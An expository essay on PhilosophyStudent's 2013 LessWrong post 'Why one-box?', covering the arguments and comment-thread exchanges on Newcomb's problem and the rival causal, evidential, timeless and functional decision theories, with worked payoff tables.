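# "Why one-box?": PhilosophyStudent's 2013 challenge to LessWrong on Newcomb's problem

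## Newcomb's problem and the post's case for two-boxing

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose among its options. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) brought it to philosophers' attention. In front of you are a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, you were studied by a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, which writers on the internet forum LessWrong call Omega. Omega put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You know all of this except what Omega predicted, and you care only about how much money you leave with.

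The case for two-boxing rests on dominance. Omega has already set up the boxes, so your choice can't change what is in them. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box gets you $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking only the opaque box gets you nothing. Either way, taking both gets you $1,000 more.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who does not study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. The reasoning is safe only when the states of the world are independent of the act, and the two main theories of rational choice disagree about what kind of independence is required.

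Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that the rational act is the one whose expected causal effects are best. Let p be your probability that the opaque box is full. Your choice cannot change the contents, so the same p goes into both sums:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that the rational act is the one that, taken as evidence, gives you the best outcome to expect. Here the probability of a full box depends on which act you suppose yourself to perform. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the sums are:

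- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Omega does not need to be nearly that accurate for the theories to conflict. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a defence of two-boxing in realistic versions of the problem, Neal (2026) calculates that EDT favours taking one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. Nozick supposed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

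### The post

LessWrong is a forum about rationality that grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues there for one-boxing. Most of its members agree with him, while academic specialists in decision theory lean toward two-boxing. In June 2013 Carl Shulman asked the forum to explain this difference in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* A couple of weeks later, on 30 June, a user called PhilosophyStudent (2013) posted *Why one-box?* PhilosophyStudent expressed sympathy with both sides, noted that the forum's one-boxers were "staunch and confident", and asked for help deciding whether to become one.

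The post is an imaginary dialogue. A one-boxer gives the arguments that PhilosophyStudent had met on LessWrong, and a character called "Me" answers as a two-boxer might. In notes between the exchanges, PhilosophyStudent admits to not knowing what the one-boxer should say next and asks readers to supply it. The label "Me" makes it easy to mistake the author for a two-boxer, and some commenters argued as if PhilosophyStudent were one. PhilosophyStudent corrected this several times in the comments, writing "I don't claim to be a two-boxer" and, near the end of a long exchange, "I'm not actually convinced by the two-boxing arguments". The post defends the weaker claim that two-boxing is a reasonable view that the forum had not refuted.

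### What the two-boxer concedes

The one-boxer in the dialogue starts from the forum's favourite argument, that people who one-box end up better off and that rationality is about winning. The two-boxer agrees that rationality is about winning, that winning means ending up with the most utility (in this problem, the most money), and that one-boxing agents win by this measure. The two-boxer also concedes that a rational decision theory to live by is one that will one-box in every future Newcomb's problem, meaning every one in which Omega has yet to make its prediction.

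A follower of CDT has good causal reasons to commit to one-boxing before Omega makes its prediction. Suppose you learn today that Omega will examine you tomorrow, and you can permanently settle now which kind of agent you will be. Your choice will affect what Omega predicts. If Omega is 99% accurate, committing to one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000, and committing to two-boxing has one of $11,000. These are the same figures EDT gives, but here they measure causal effects, so CDT favours committing to one-boxing. Once Omega has made its prediction, nothing you do can change it, and CDT again favours taking both boxes, for an extra $1,000.

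So the two-boxer judges agents and acts differently, and PhilosophyStudent thinks the usual argument from winning confuses the two judgments. When the one-boxer complains that only a "strange convoluted" idea of winning could make two-boxing the winning choice, "Me" replies that they have moved from discussing winning decisions to discussing winning agents. Both sides mean the same thing by winning, but they disagree about how much of an agent's winnings to attribute to the decision.

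PhilosophyStudent defines "decision" and "agent type" only in the comments, after a reader called Creutzer objected that the two cannot be separated. For the two-boxer, a decision is "a proposition that the agent can make true or false at will", something the agent can bring about with certainty at the moment of choice. The agent type is whatever Omega based its prediction on, and PhilosophyStudent suggests the agent's brain state at the time. It could also be a broad category, as in Neal's realistic cases, where predictors group people by facts such as education or blood pressure and then predict from what others in the group have done. A type like that is plainly distinct from the decision. Neal also builds the separation into the rules of the problem. After the boxes are full, participants have plenty of time to think and are free, in the ordinary sense, to change their minds.

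The comments give control as the reason to care about decisions in this sense, even if types are what bring in the money. You can choose whether to take one box or two, but you can't now change the brain state that Omega examined. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the point with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. Your friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you can follow the advice without looking at the signal, or without having the friend. A one-boxer has to turn down advice that anyone who knew the contents and wished them well would give.

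A one-boxer could grant that two-boxing is the better decision but say that asking about decisions is pointless because only winning matters. PhilosophyStudent says that nobody would then disagree, but had understood LessWrong, and Yudkowsky in particular, to be making the stronger claim that two-boxers are wrong about what to decide. PhilosophyStudent asks for the argument that would show this.

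### How much of the money did the decision cause?

The dialogue gives this rule for dividing up the winnings: "We credit the decision with the winning that it causes." A reader called Strilanc could not see what winning there was to credit, since two-boxers lose. PhilosophyStudent replied that winning here comes in degrees. Every agent ends up with some sum of money, and we can ask how much of it is due to any given feature of the agent. If an agent has blue hair, for example, a natural way to find out how much of the money is due to the hair is to ask what causal effect the hair had on the amount received. The two-boxer treats the decision the same way.

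Strilanc pressed again, saying that the causal effect of two-boxing is to get $1,000 in place of $1,000,000. This time PhilosophyStudent gave figures:

| | Credit to the decision | Credit to the agent type | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The winning type is the one-boxing type, since a million is more than a thousand. The winning decision is two-boxing, since a thousand is more than nothing. The two-boxer's credits add up to $2,000, though, which is twice what such an agent takes home. PhilosophyStudent had warned of "some double counting", and one can see where it comes from by setting out each type against each act, on the assumption that Omega has read the type correctly:

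| Agent type at the time of prediction | Takes the opaque box alone | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing type (opaque box full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing type (opaque box empty) | $0 | $1,000 |

Within a row, the contents of the boxes stay fixed and only the act changes. Taking two boxes instead of one adds $1,000 in both rows, and this gain is credited to the decision to two-box. Within a column, the act stays fixed and the type changes, which is worth $1,000,000 in both columns.

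With a good predictor, nearly everyone ends up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, though several replies dispute whether the other two are possible at all. The difference between those two agents is $999,000, which is the million the one-boxer gains by being the right type, less the thousand the one-boxer gives up by taking only one box. Strilanc compared these two cells and attributed the whole difference to the act, whereas the two-boxer compares the cells within each row.

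PhilosophyStudent counts the $1,000 in the clear box twice. The two-boxing type leads its owner to take both boxes, so the $1,000 is credited once to the type and again to the decision. If PhilosophyStudent had credited the types only with what Omega puts in the opaque box, the entries would have been $1,000,000 for the one-boxing type and $0 for the two-boxing type, and each agent's credits would have added up to the money received.

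The zero for one-boxing is also odd, because a person who picks up a full box does, in a perfectly good sense, cause themselves to receive a million dollars. Neal, who sides with the two-boxers, describes the causal effect of one-boxing as receiving whatever the opaque box holds. The zero makes sense only if one leaves out the opaque box, which both options include, and this seems to be what the post means by "ignoring a constant value". Only the difference between the two decision credits then matters, and that difference is the same $1,000 that separates the two lines of the CDT calculation.

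The scheme of credits therefore cannot be an independent argument for CDT. Readers who already think that an act should be credited only with its causal effects will find it obvious to read the table by rows, while those who think that the choice and the prediction belong together will find it just as obvious to read along the diagonal. PhilosophyStudent comes close to admitting this in the first note to readers, asking whether people simply feel that the causal way of attributing winnings is crazy and whether anyone can give a reason for that feeling. The scheme does help answer the charge that two-boxers do not care about winning or have redefined the word, since they count the same dollars as everyone else.

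### A narrow sense of "unfair"

The one-boxer then objects that if two-boxing is rational, the two-boxer has to explain the empty box by calling Newcomb's problem unfair, which seems an absurd thing to say about a scenario. In the dialogue, "Me" accepts the word but defines an unfair problem narrowly, as one in which the winning agent is not the one who makes the winning decision. This happens in Newcomb's problem because the money depends on both the agent's decision and the agent's type, which Omega examined. In an ordinary choice, such as between a $10 note and a $20 note on a table, only the decision affects the payoff, so the agent who does best is also the one who decides best. "Me" argues that it should be no surprise if this stops being true when something else also affects the payoff.

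Used like this, the word doesn't mean that anyone has rigged the game. Academic two-boxers are sometimes blunter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they respond to the wealth of one-boxers by claiming that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Qiaochu_Yuan, a one-boxer who argued with PhilosophyStudent at length, had seen a similar idea in the philosophical literature, that a universe might happen to reward users of a particular decision theory and that their success would not show whether the theory was rational. PhilosophyStudent had read papers that sounded like this but doubted that most two-boxers meant it, and suspected that they were trying to express the distinction between agents and decisions in different words.

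Schwarz makes the same point without using the word "unfair". People who fly business class are on the whole richer than people who fly economy, but it does not follow that flying business class would make you richer. The one-boxers who left with a million had in effect a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and they took the smaller sum. The two-boxers who left with a thousand had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. On this view, the one-boxers had better options but chose the worse of them, as the rows of the type-and-act table show. The comparison with air travel is imperfect because nobody gives passengers a fortune for being predicted to book business class, whereas Omega awards the million based on a prediction of this very choice. A one-boxer will say that this difference is decisive.

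### The colour-and-number game

Another reader, pjeby, thought the position was a plain contradiction, because the two-boxer says that one ought to two-box but ought not to be the sort of person who two-boxes. PhilosophyStudent answered with a small game. You choose a colour, red or blue, and then a number from 1 to 4, and you get that many dollars. Red adds nothing to this, while blue adds $5 but fixes your number at 1.

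The comment then says that there is no contradiction in holding that the optimal number is 1 and the optimal colour is blue. The "1" is apparently a slip for 4. By the rules just given 4 is the best number to pick, and if 1 really were the best, blue would cost the player nothing and the game would illustrate nothing. With the slip put right, the sums are these:

- Red, then 4: $0 + $4 = $4
- Blue, with 1 as the presumed number: $5 + $1 = $6

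The comment doesn't say whether the presumed 1 actually pays its dollar, but even if it doesn't, blue pays $5 and is still the better choice. The best number on its own is 4, but the best plan for the whole game includes the worst number on offer. If the 1 does pay, a player who goes for blue gives up $3 on the number to get $5 on the colour, and finishes $2 ahead. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxing type gives up $1,000 on the act, gets $1,000,000 from Omega, and finishes $999,000 ahead. In both cases, the two-boxer can say that the best program includes a poor decision and that the loss is well worth taking. The advice depends on what you are choosing: an algorithm for problems that Omega has not yet predicted should one-box, but if the boxes are already full or empty and you are choosing only what to pick up, you should take both.

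Philosophers who defend CDT make a version of this point too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. The article adds a distinction that the post lacks, between judging an act in light of the mistakes that led to it and judging it given the circumstances as they are. Someone who arrives at the boxes disposed to take both has prepared badly. A maximally rational agent would not be taking both boxes, but doing so is still rational for someone already in that position.

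The game answers the charge of contradiction, which is all PhilosophyStudent uses it for, but it is weaker as an analogy for Newcomb's problem. Colour and number are separate moves, and a player who chooses blue never chooses a number, so can't have chosen a bad one. The one-boxer in front of a full box does make a choice, and according to the two-boxer it is a bad one. The comparison holds only if a decision is as distinct from the agent's type as a number is from a colour. PhilosophyStudent recognised that critics could attack this point, and told pjeby that they would need a serious argument that, for instance, decisions and algorithms are the same thing.

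## Replies that rationality means winning

The one-boxer in *Why one-box?* starts from a slogan that goes back to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), where Yudkowsky wrote that "Rational agents should WIN". Forum members usually repeat it as "rationalists should win". Winning can include other people's happiness, if you value it. Yudkowsky complains that philosophers start with an idea of what a reasonable decision looks like, then blame Omega when the people who decide that way end up poor. He would start with the agents who leave with the most money, work out what kind of agent tends to do that, and revise the idea of "reasonable" to fit.

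He also proposes a test of rationality. By this test, a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. You might envy someone their genes if Omega rewarded genes, but you can make any choice you like. He applies the test to a passage from James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the account of anyone he expects to refuse an extra $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and is not. Rachel admits she would have been better off as the refusing type, but says she wishes she had Irene's options and does not approve of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies, "Just do the act you envy."

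This is a good retort only if Rachel envies the act. She says she envies the full account, and if she had one she would take the $1,000 as well. She believes that refusing it now would leave her with nothing. The test counts against her only if the choice brings the million, and she denies that it does.

Philosophers had been having this argument for thirty years under the name "Why ain'cha rich?", the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers who think themselves smart. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed, writing that by the time the two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had". He preferred to say that Omega "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the choice does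 not cause the reward. He wanted one-boxers to accept at least that a good enough predictor can make irrationality profitable, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded with regret that they can consistently deny this, and called the dispute a standoff.

### Money and "caused gain"

In the comments on *Why one-box?*, Strilanc accused the two-boxer of changing the goal, arguing that the task is to maximise the money you receive, not a related quantity such as "caused gain". Strilanc compared this to two-boxers who would happily give up $999,000 to defy the predictor, and so add a payoff that is not in the problem.

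PhilosophyStudent answered that "caused gain" is only the rule two-boxers use to credit gains to decisions, and that their goal is still money. Two-boxers never knowingly give up a dollar to do better on some other measure, so the comparison with people who pay for defiance fails. But one can still fairly ask what two-boxers hope to achieve when they expect to leave with only $1,000.

The philosophy paper *Two-boxing is irrational* examines the aim of someone who has decided to take both boxes but has not done it yet. Their aim can't be to get the most money, because they think people who one-box get a million and they will get a thousand. It can't be to get at least $1,000 either, since one-boxing would very probably achieve that too. The only aim left is "getting more than I would if I were to one-box".

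The paper accepts that people can have such aims, but holds that one justifies an act only if it combines with the person's beliefs to produce another aim that can be stated without the word "would". Suppose you want to make more from a deal than your rival would have made in your place, and you believe your rival would have made $1 million. You now have an ordinary aim, to make more than $1 million. This aim rules out an easy deal worth $900,000, but gives you no reason to choose between an honest deal worth $2 million and a dishonest one worth $3 million.

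The committed two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would get them nothing, so their ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. According to the paper, this aim can't favour two-boxing, because all the evidence links one-boxing with a million, and so the two-boxer has to admit that they will get more than nothing if they one-box. The one-boxer's plain aim, by contrast, is to get the million, which two-boxing would probably not achieve.

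A two-boxer should object to the step about getting more than nothing. If you believe the opaque box is empty, you believe the only money on offer is in the clear box, and wanting more than nothing seems an excellent reason to take it. The paper's answer works only if one-boxing counts as a way of getting more than nothing because it is evidence of a million. EDT and CDT already disagree about whether to count it that way, so the argument will not convert anyone. It does show that the case for two-boxing rests on claims about what would happen if you acted otherwise. Lewis had said the same about his own reasons and saw nothing wrong with them.

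### A daughter's life

Qiaochu_Yuan thought that two-boxers do not take the stakes seriously, and asked them to suppose that Omega offers to spare their daughter's life instead of giving them a million dollars. Qiaochu_Yuan would take one box without hesitation, even with no decision theory to support it, and reasoned that if a long argument leads to a conclusion you know is wrong, it must contain a mistake, even if you can't find it.

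PhilosophyStudent replied that the daughter dies because of the type of agent the parent was in the past, which the parent can't now change, and wrote, "It's unclear that someone is irrational for exerting the best influence they can". Qiaochu_Yuan asked whether PhilosophyStudent, in that situation, would not even try to stop thinking this way. Neither persuaded the other, and they agreed to end the discussion.

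The higher stakes do not affect the dominance argument. If Omega has already settled the daughter's fate, as it must have for this to be Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes still gets the parent $1,000 more whether she lives or dies. The stakes do make that conclusion harder to accept. This gives the reply some force, because philosophers often reject an argument when its conclusion is incredible enough, but it can persuade only people who find this conclusion incredible, and PhilosophyStudent did not.

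Yudkowsky's post has a similar case that is less one-sided. Your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The clear box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. A two-boxer can make the same emotional appeal, because a parent who takes only the opaque box leaves behind the only medicine if that box is empty.

Higher stakes do matter to someone who is unsure which theory is right. In *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, Shulman pointed out that even modest confidence in a theory that one-boxes could justify one-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under EDT, and $1,000 less under CDT. If it makes sense to weigh these figures against each other, a chance of about one in a thousand that EDT is right is enough to justify one-boxing, and an even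 smaller chance is enough if a life replaces the million. This gives an undecided person a reason to take one box, but it doesn't show where the two-boxer's argument goes wrong.

### Submitting code

ThrustVectoring became a confident one-boxer by imagining that you submit a computer program to make the choice for you. It is much more obvious that you should submit a program that one-boxes than that you should one-box yourself, and even under CDT you should submit the one-boxing program. ThrustVectoring argued by analogy that if you should run one-boxing code, you should decide to one-box.

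PhilosophyStudent accepted the first part and rejected the analogy. The two-boxer would submit the one-boxing program but say that you should not run it later. Creutzer objected that "You have to run what you submitted." PhilosophyStudent agreed and said that submitting the program therefore commits you to a later irrational act, which is worth accepting for the same reason as the bad number in the colour-and-number game.

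This reply is consistent, so the code example can't refute the two-boxer. PhilosophyStudent thought the example too close to the original problem to change anyone's intuitions, since people who don't already favour one-boxing will treat the program just as they treat the agent. But if you really must run what you submitted, you have nothing left to decide when the boxes arrive, and it is odd to call an action irrational when you had no alternative. The two-boxer's position requires a real choice at that point, and Creutzer disputed that there was one.

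Philosophers have written a lot about cases in which it is rational to make yourself irrational, much of it following Derek Parfit. In the thread of 19 June, Yudkowsky said that LessWrong throws all this "completely out the window". He was worried about programmers building an AI from a theory that implies the AI will end up "rationally irrational", which he thought "ought to give you the screaming willies". That is a good reason for a programmer to want a different theory, but it doesn't show that the two-boxer has misjudged the act.

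### "Taboo 'optimal'"

When PhilosophyStudent told pjeby that the optimal program one-boxes while the optimal decision is to two-box, pjeby answered, "Taboo 'optimal'." On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word is to stop using it and say what you mean in other terms. Two-boxers and one-boxers make the same predictions about who will leave with how much money, so according to pjeby they disagree only about the definition of a word. If the two meanings are called "alberzle-optimal" and "bargulum-optimal", pjeby argued, two-boxing is the first and not the second, "at which point there is nothing left to discuss".

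PhilosophyStudent did not reply to this comment but had discussed the same idea with Qiaochu_Yuan. PhilosophyStudent agreed that a dispute about words would be uninteresting, and said they had first guessed that the two camps were having one. Qiaochu_Yuan thought the dispute was about more than words, because two-boxers believe they should really take both boxes if they face a real Newcomb's problem, which is a disagreement "about what you should actually do".

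Qiaochu_Yuan is right about this. If a one-boxer and a two-boxer faced the same boxes and couldn't use the word "optimal", the two-boxer would still take the clear box and the one-boxer would still leave it. People can agree on every prediction and still disagree about what to do. pjeby's reply does show that no further fact about Omega or the money would settle the matter, because the two sides already agree on those facts.

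### Fair and unfair problems

Another reader of *Why one-box?* objected that every decision theory fails somewhere, and that nobody had shown why Newcomb's problem should count for more than other problems. An anonymous commenter had once raised the same objection and been persuaded by the answer, which was that you can build a problem against any theory by naming it. For example, Omega could give an extra million to everyone who does not use TDT. Since this can be done to every theory, losing in this way doesn't count against any of them. But some problems defeat one theory and can't be made to defeat another without naming it.

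The commenter put Newcomb's problem in this second group, together with a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Twins will choose alike, so two followers of CDT both defect and do worse than two followers of TDT, who both cooperate. A theory that loses only in problems that mention it by name is better than one that also loses in cases like these.

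The commenter admitted that this argument would fail if every theory lost on some problem that does not name it. A reader called Decius suggested a possible example, a puzzle in which pirates who are all psychological twins divide treasure, but could not work out what TDT would do in it, so the suggestion remained untested.

Yudkowsky defined fairness more exactly in the thread of 19 June. A problem is fair if it rewards you for your decision, regardless of how you reach it. Omega would treat you the same whether you reached that decision by maximising expected utility or by picking the first option in alphabetical order. It would be unfair for Omega to read your source code and punish you for using CDT while sparing someone who two-boxes for another reason. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair.

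Newcomb's problem can still be "unfair" in the two-boxer's narrow sense, which concerns what the act causes, not what Omega responds to. Yudkowsky's definition of fairness answers the complaint that Omega is biased against a particular theory, but it does not answer the claim that whether the money is there is already settled when you choose.

Yudkowsky also recognised that each theory has its own class of problems on which it does best. CDT's class contains the problems in which only your physical act affects the payoff. TDT's class includes all of these, where it acts just as CDT does, and adds problems in which other agents know or share your algorithm. Updateless decision theory (UDT), developed by Wei Dai, covers cases that even TDT does not. In one of them, Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if you would pay once you reached town. If you wouldn't, you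 are left in the desert because of what you would have done in town, even though you never get there. TDT gives up nothing on the problems that CDT handles well, which is a better argument for TDT over CDT than the word "fair" is. UDT in turn improves on TDT, since it does better in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

Lewis had already shown that there is something to the idea that certain theories resist this kind of trap. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will leave the million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, EDT condemns one-boxing unless it raises the probability of a full box by at least 0.001. There are three possibilities:

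- EDT condemns one-boxing. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, and EDT recommends it after all.
- EDT condemns two-boxing. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, and EDT recommends that.
- EDT condemns neither. The predictor then never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000, and EDT condemns one-boxing.

Lewis and other two-boxers drew the moral that if a predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis thought that one-boxers could deny this, because announcing a large reward for a choice makes it the choice that EDT recommends. By EDT's standard, then, no predictor can announce a large reward for the irrational choice.

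EDT can lose in other ways, however. Schwarz, in a 2021 blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, describes a betting problem from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time, and you have to bet on one of them:

| Your bet | If your team wins | If your team loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

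Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win or lose. EDT prefers the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. Followers of EDT therefore always bet on the Red Sox and lose 70 cents a game on average, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and make 70 cents. The payoffs depend only on the bet and the game, so Yudkowsky could not call the problem unfair. He was not defending EDT, so this need not trouble him, but anyone who one-boxes on EDT's advice because one-boxers get rich has to explain why the same argument does not count against EDT here.

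Schwarz concludes that comparing people's wealth shows who chose well only if they all faced the same choice, and that the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. He would hold fixed everything outside the chooser's control, including the contents of the opaque box, in which case two-boxers always come out $1,000 ahead. An evidentialist would group people by what they know when they choose, in which case one-boxers come out far ahead. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without assuming what he wants to prove, and says that his opponents can't justify theirs either. If he is right, "rationalists should win" cannot settle the dispute, because both sides can accept it and still disagree about which people to compare.

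### What CDT would rewrite itself to do

Another argument is based on what CDT recommends about itself rather than on comparing people. In the 19 June thread, PhilosophyStudent wrote that no smart person should want to follow CDT in every situation, and that "all CDTers should have decided to become one-boxers" if they could, because CDT implies that this is the best decision. A commenter replied that CDT recommends something narrower, which Yudkowsky illustrated with an example.

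Suppose an agent using CDT can rewrite its own source code at 7pm. If Omega will read the code later that evening, the agent has the usual causal reasons to commit to one-boxing. If Omega read the code at 6:59pm, the rewrite can't change what Omega saw, so CDT still favours taking both boxes. The agent therefore rewrites itself to one-box if Omega looked after 7pm and to two-box if Omega looked before. In Yudkowsky's example, the Omega that looked earlier foresees this rewrite and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

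PhilosophyStudent's claim therefore holds only for predictions that the rewrite can still influence. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, you hear about the game after Omega has filled the boxes. Someone who had never prepared for it could follow all of CDT's advice, including its advice on self-improvement, and still take both boxes.

PhilosophyStudent accepted the correction, restricted the claim to problems in which the prediction has not yet occurred, and blamed the original wording on "the sin of brevity". *Why one-box?* has the same restriction. The restricted claim is still slightly too generous to CDT, because rewriting the agent's code helps only if it can affect the evidence Omega uses, and an Omega that read the code at 6:59pm might not make its prediction until 8pm. The commenter added that all this was already part of the standard picture and didn't change the arguments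 about unprepared agents. PhilosophyStudent then conceded that an earlier claim, apparently that LessWrong members who have not studied decision theory do not really disagree with philosophers, was "perhaps" too strong.

Robert_Unwin made a similar slip in the comments on *Why one-box?*. He called the two-boxer's interest in what decisions cause "extremely brittle", because an agent that expected Newcomb's problems and could modify itself would immediately lose that interest. But the agent that modifies itself at 7pm loses only part of it, since it still reasons causally about any Omega that examined it before 7pm.

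Yudkowsky drew the stronger conclusion from the example that CDT "must be wrong". A theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it and is free to replace it would choose to keep it, and CDT fails this test on a problem that he regards as fair. PhilosophyStudent had already questioned the assumption behind this argument, since on the two-boxer's view the best theory to adopt need not be the one that gives the correct choice of boxes.

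The exception for 6:59pm does look strange, since it makes the agent treat two equally accurate Omegas differently because of a single minute. A two-boxer will say that the minute separates what the agent can still affect from what it can't. For someone designing an AI, failing the test is a serious practical defect, because the AI will not keep the theory it started with. But Yudkowsky's argument counts against two-boxing itself only if a correct theory of choice must also be the best one to have, and a defender of CDT can reject that premise.

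## Causal and logical consequences of a decision

To choose between one box and two, you compare what would happen if you did each. You will only do one, so you need a rule for what else to change when you imagine doing the other. Under CDT, you change the act and whatever the act causes. Under TDT, you change the output of the algorithm that produces the act and everything else that depends on that output, including Omega's prediction if Omega made it by running the algorithm. Much of the disagreement in the comments on *Why one-box?* is about this difference.

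### Salamon's diagrams

Qiaochu_Yuan referred PhilosophyStudent to Anna Salamon, whose LessWrong post *Decision theory* sets out the rival rules as causal graphs. A causal graph, as *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* explains, divides a model of the world into nodes and joins them with arrows for causal connections. Salamon takes her method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and introduces it with a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sun and the day of the week affect how many people come. To find out what would have happened if last Wednesday had been sunny, you do the following:

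1. Leave the day at Wednesday.
2. Set the weather to "sunny" and ignore the arrow that runs into it from the season.
3. Work out the number of beach-goers, using the probabilities already in the graph.

Salamon calls the second step "surgery". For a choice, you also have to decide which node to operate on, and she gives three options:

| Node the agent sets | What changes with it | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy that has not scanned the agent |
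|---|---|---|---|
| Its act | Only what the act causes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Its "innards", the circuitry between its senses and its actions | The act, and anything else the circuitry physically affects, such as Omega's scan | One box | Defect |
| The output of its algorithm | The act, and every other place where the algorithm runs or someone predicts it | One box | Cooperate |

A CDT agent treats its decision as setting its act. The act does not affect Omega's prediction, so the agent has to give that prediction the same probability whichever act it imagines. A TDT agent treats its decision as setting the output of its algorithm, a piece of mathematics that Salamon calls a "Platonic mathematical computation". Both the act and Omega's belief about the act follow from it. An agent that treats its decision as setting its circuitry reaches the same answer as TDT in Newcomb's problem, but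 not in a prisoner's dilemma against an AI that runs the same algorithm and has never examined the agent. The agent's circuitry has no physical influence on that AI, so only the TDT agent has a reason to cooperate.

Suppose Omega runs your algorithm and reads the result correctly 99% of the time, whatever the result is. If you set the output to "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and your expected payoff is $990,000. If you set it to "two boxes", the box is full only when Omega misreads the result, and your expected payoff is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures by treating your act as evidence, while TDT calculates them by tracing what follows from the algorithm's output.

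An FDT agent also chooses by working out which output of its decision function would have the best result. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, FDT recommends taking one box even when both boxes are transparent. You can see the million, but Omega put it there after predicting what you would do on seeing it, and an agent who would take both boxes rarely sees the million.

### Where TDT and EDT differ

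In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Susan enjoys smoking and has to decide whether to smoke. Say the pleasure is worth $1,000 to her and cancer would cost her $1,000,000, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. A simple application of EDT gives:

- Smoking: $1,000 − 0.8 × $1,000,000 = −$799,000
- Not smoking: −0.2 × $1,000,000 = −$200,000

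Under EDT, Susan should not smoke, although abstaining would not improve her health. Under TDT, the lesion does not depend on the output of her algorithm, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever output she imagines. Smoking is therefore worth $1,000 more than abstaining, as it is under CDT.

Defenders of EDT reply that Susan can feel her craving for a cigarette. The craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence and she may as well smoke. Neal answers with a version in which everyone has the same craving and the lesion works by changing which decision theory people use. Her craving is then no longer evidence of the lesion, and smoking again seems to be the wrong choice under EDT.

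### "Out of the sky uncaused"

Qiaochu_Yuan complained that two-boxers think decisions can "just fall out of the sky uncaused". Omega examined the brain state that caused the choice, yet CDT cuts the causal link between the two. PhilosophyStudent answered that the cut is a way of working out an act's effects, and that two-boxers can accept that acts have causes. Medical researchers do something similar when they assign a treatment at random, without believing that patients outside the trial take it for no reason.

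A reader, framsey, asked whether one-boxers don't treat algorithms the same way. The replies addressed a different part of the comment, but a discussion under Salamon's post had already covered this point. An agent ignores the arrows leading into whichever node it sets and treats that node as uncorrelated with everything not downstream of it. TDT therefore cuts arrows too, so Qiaochu_Yuan's complaint alone can't show that CDT cuts them in the wrong place.

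Creutzer's more precise objection was that CDT changes the act while holding the agent's type fixed. Creutzer called it "logically impossible" to be one type when Omega looks and then act like another. If so, the type-and-act table should have no entry for a one-boxing type who takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, or for a two-boxing type who takes one box and gets nothing.

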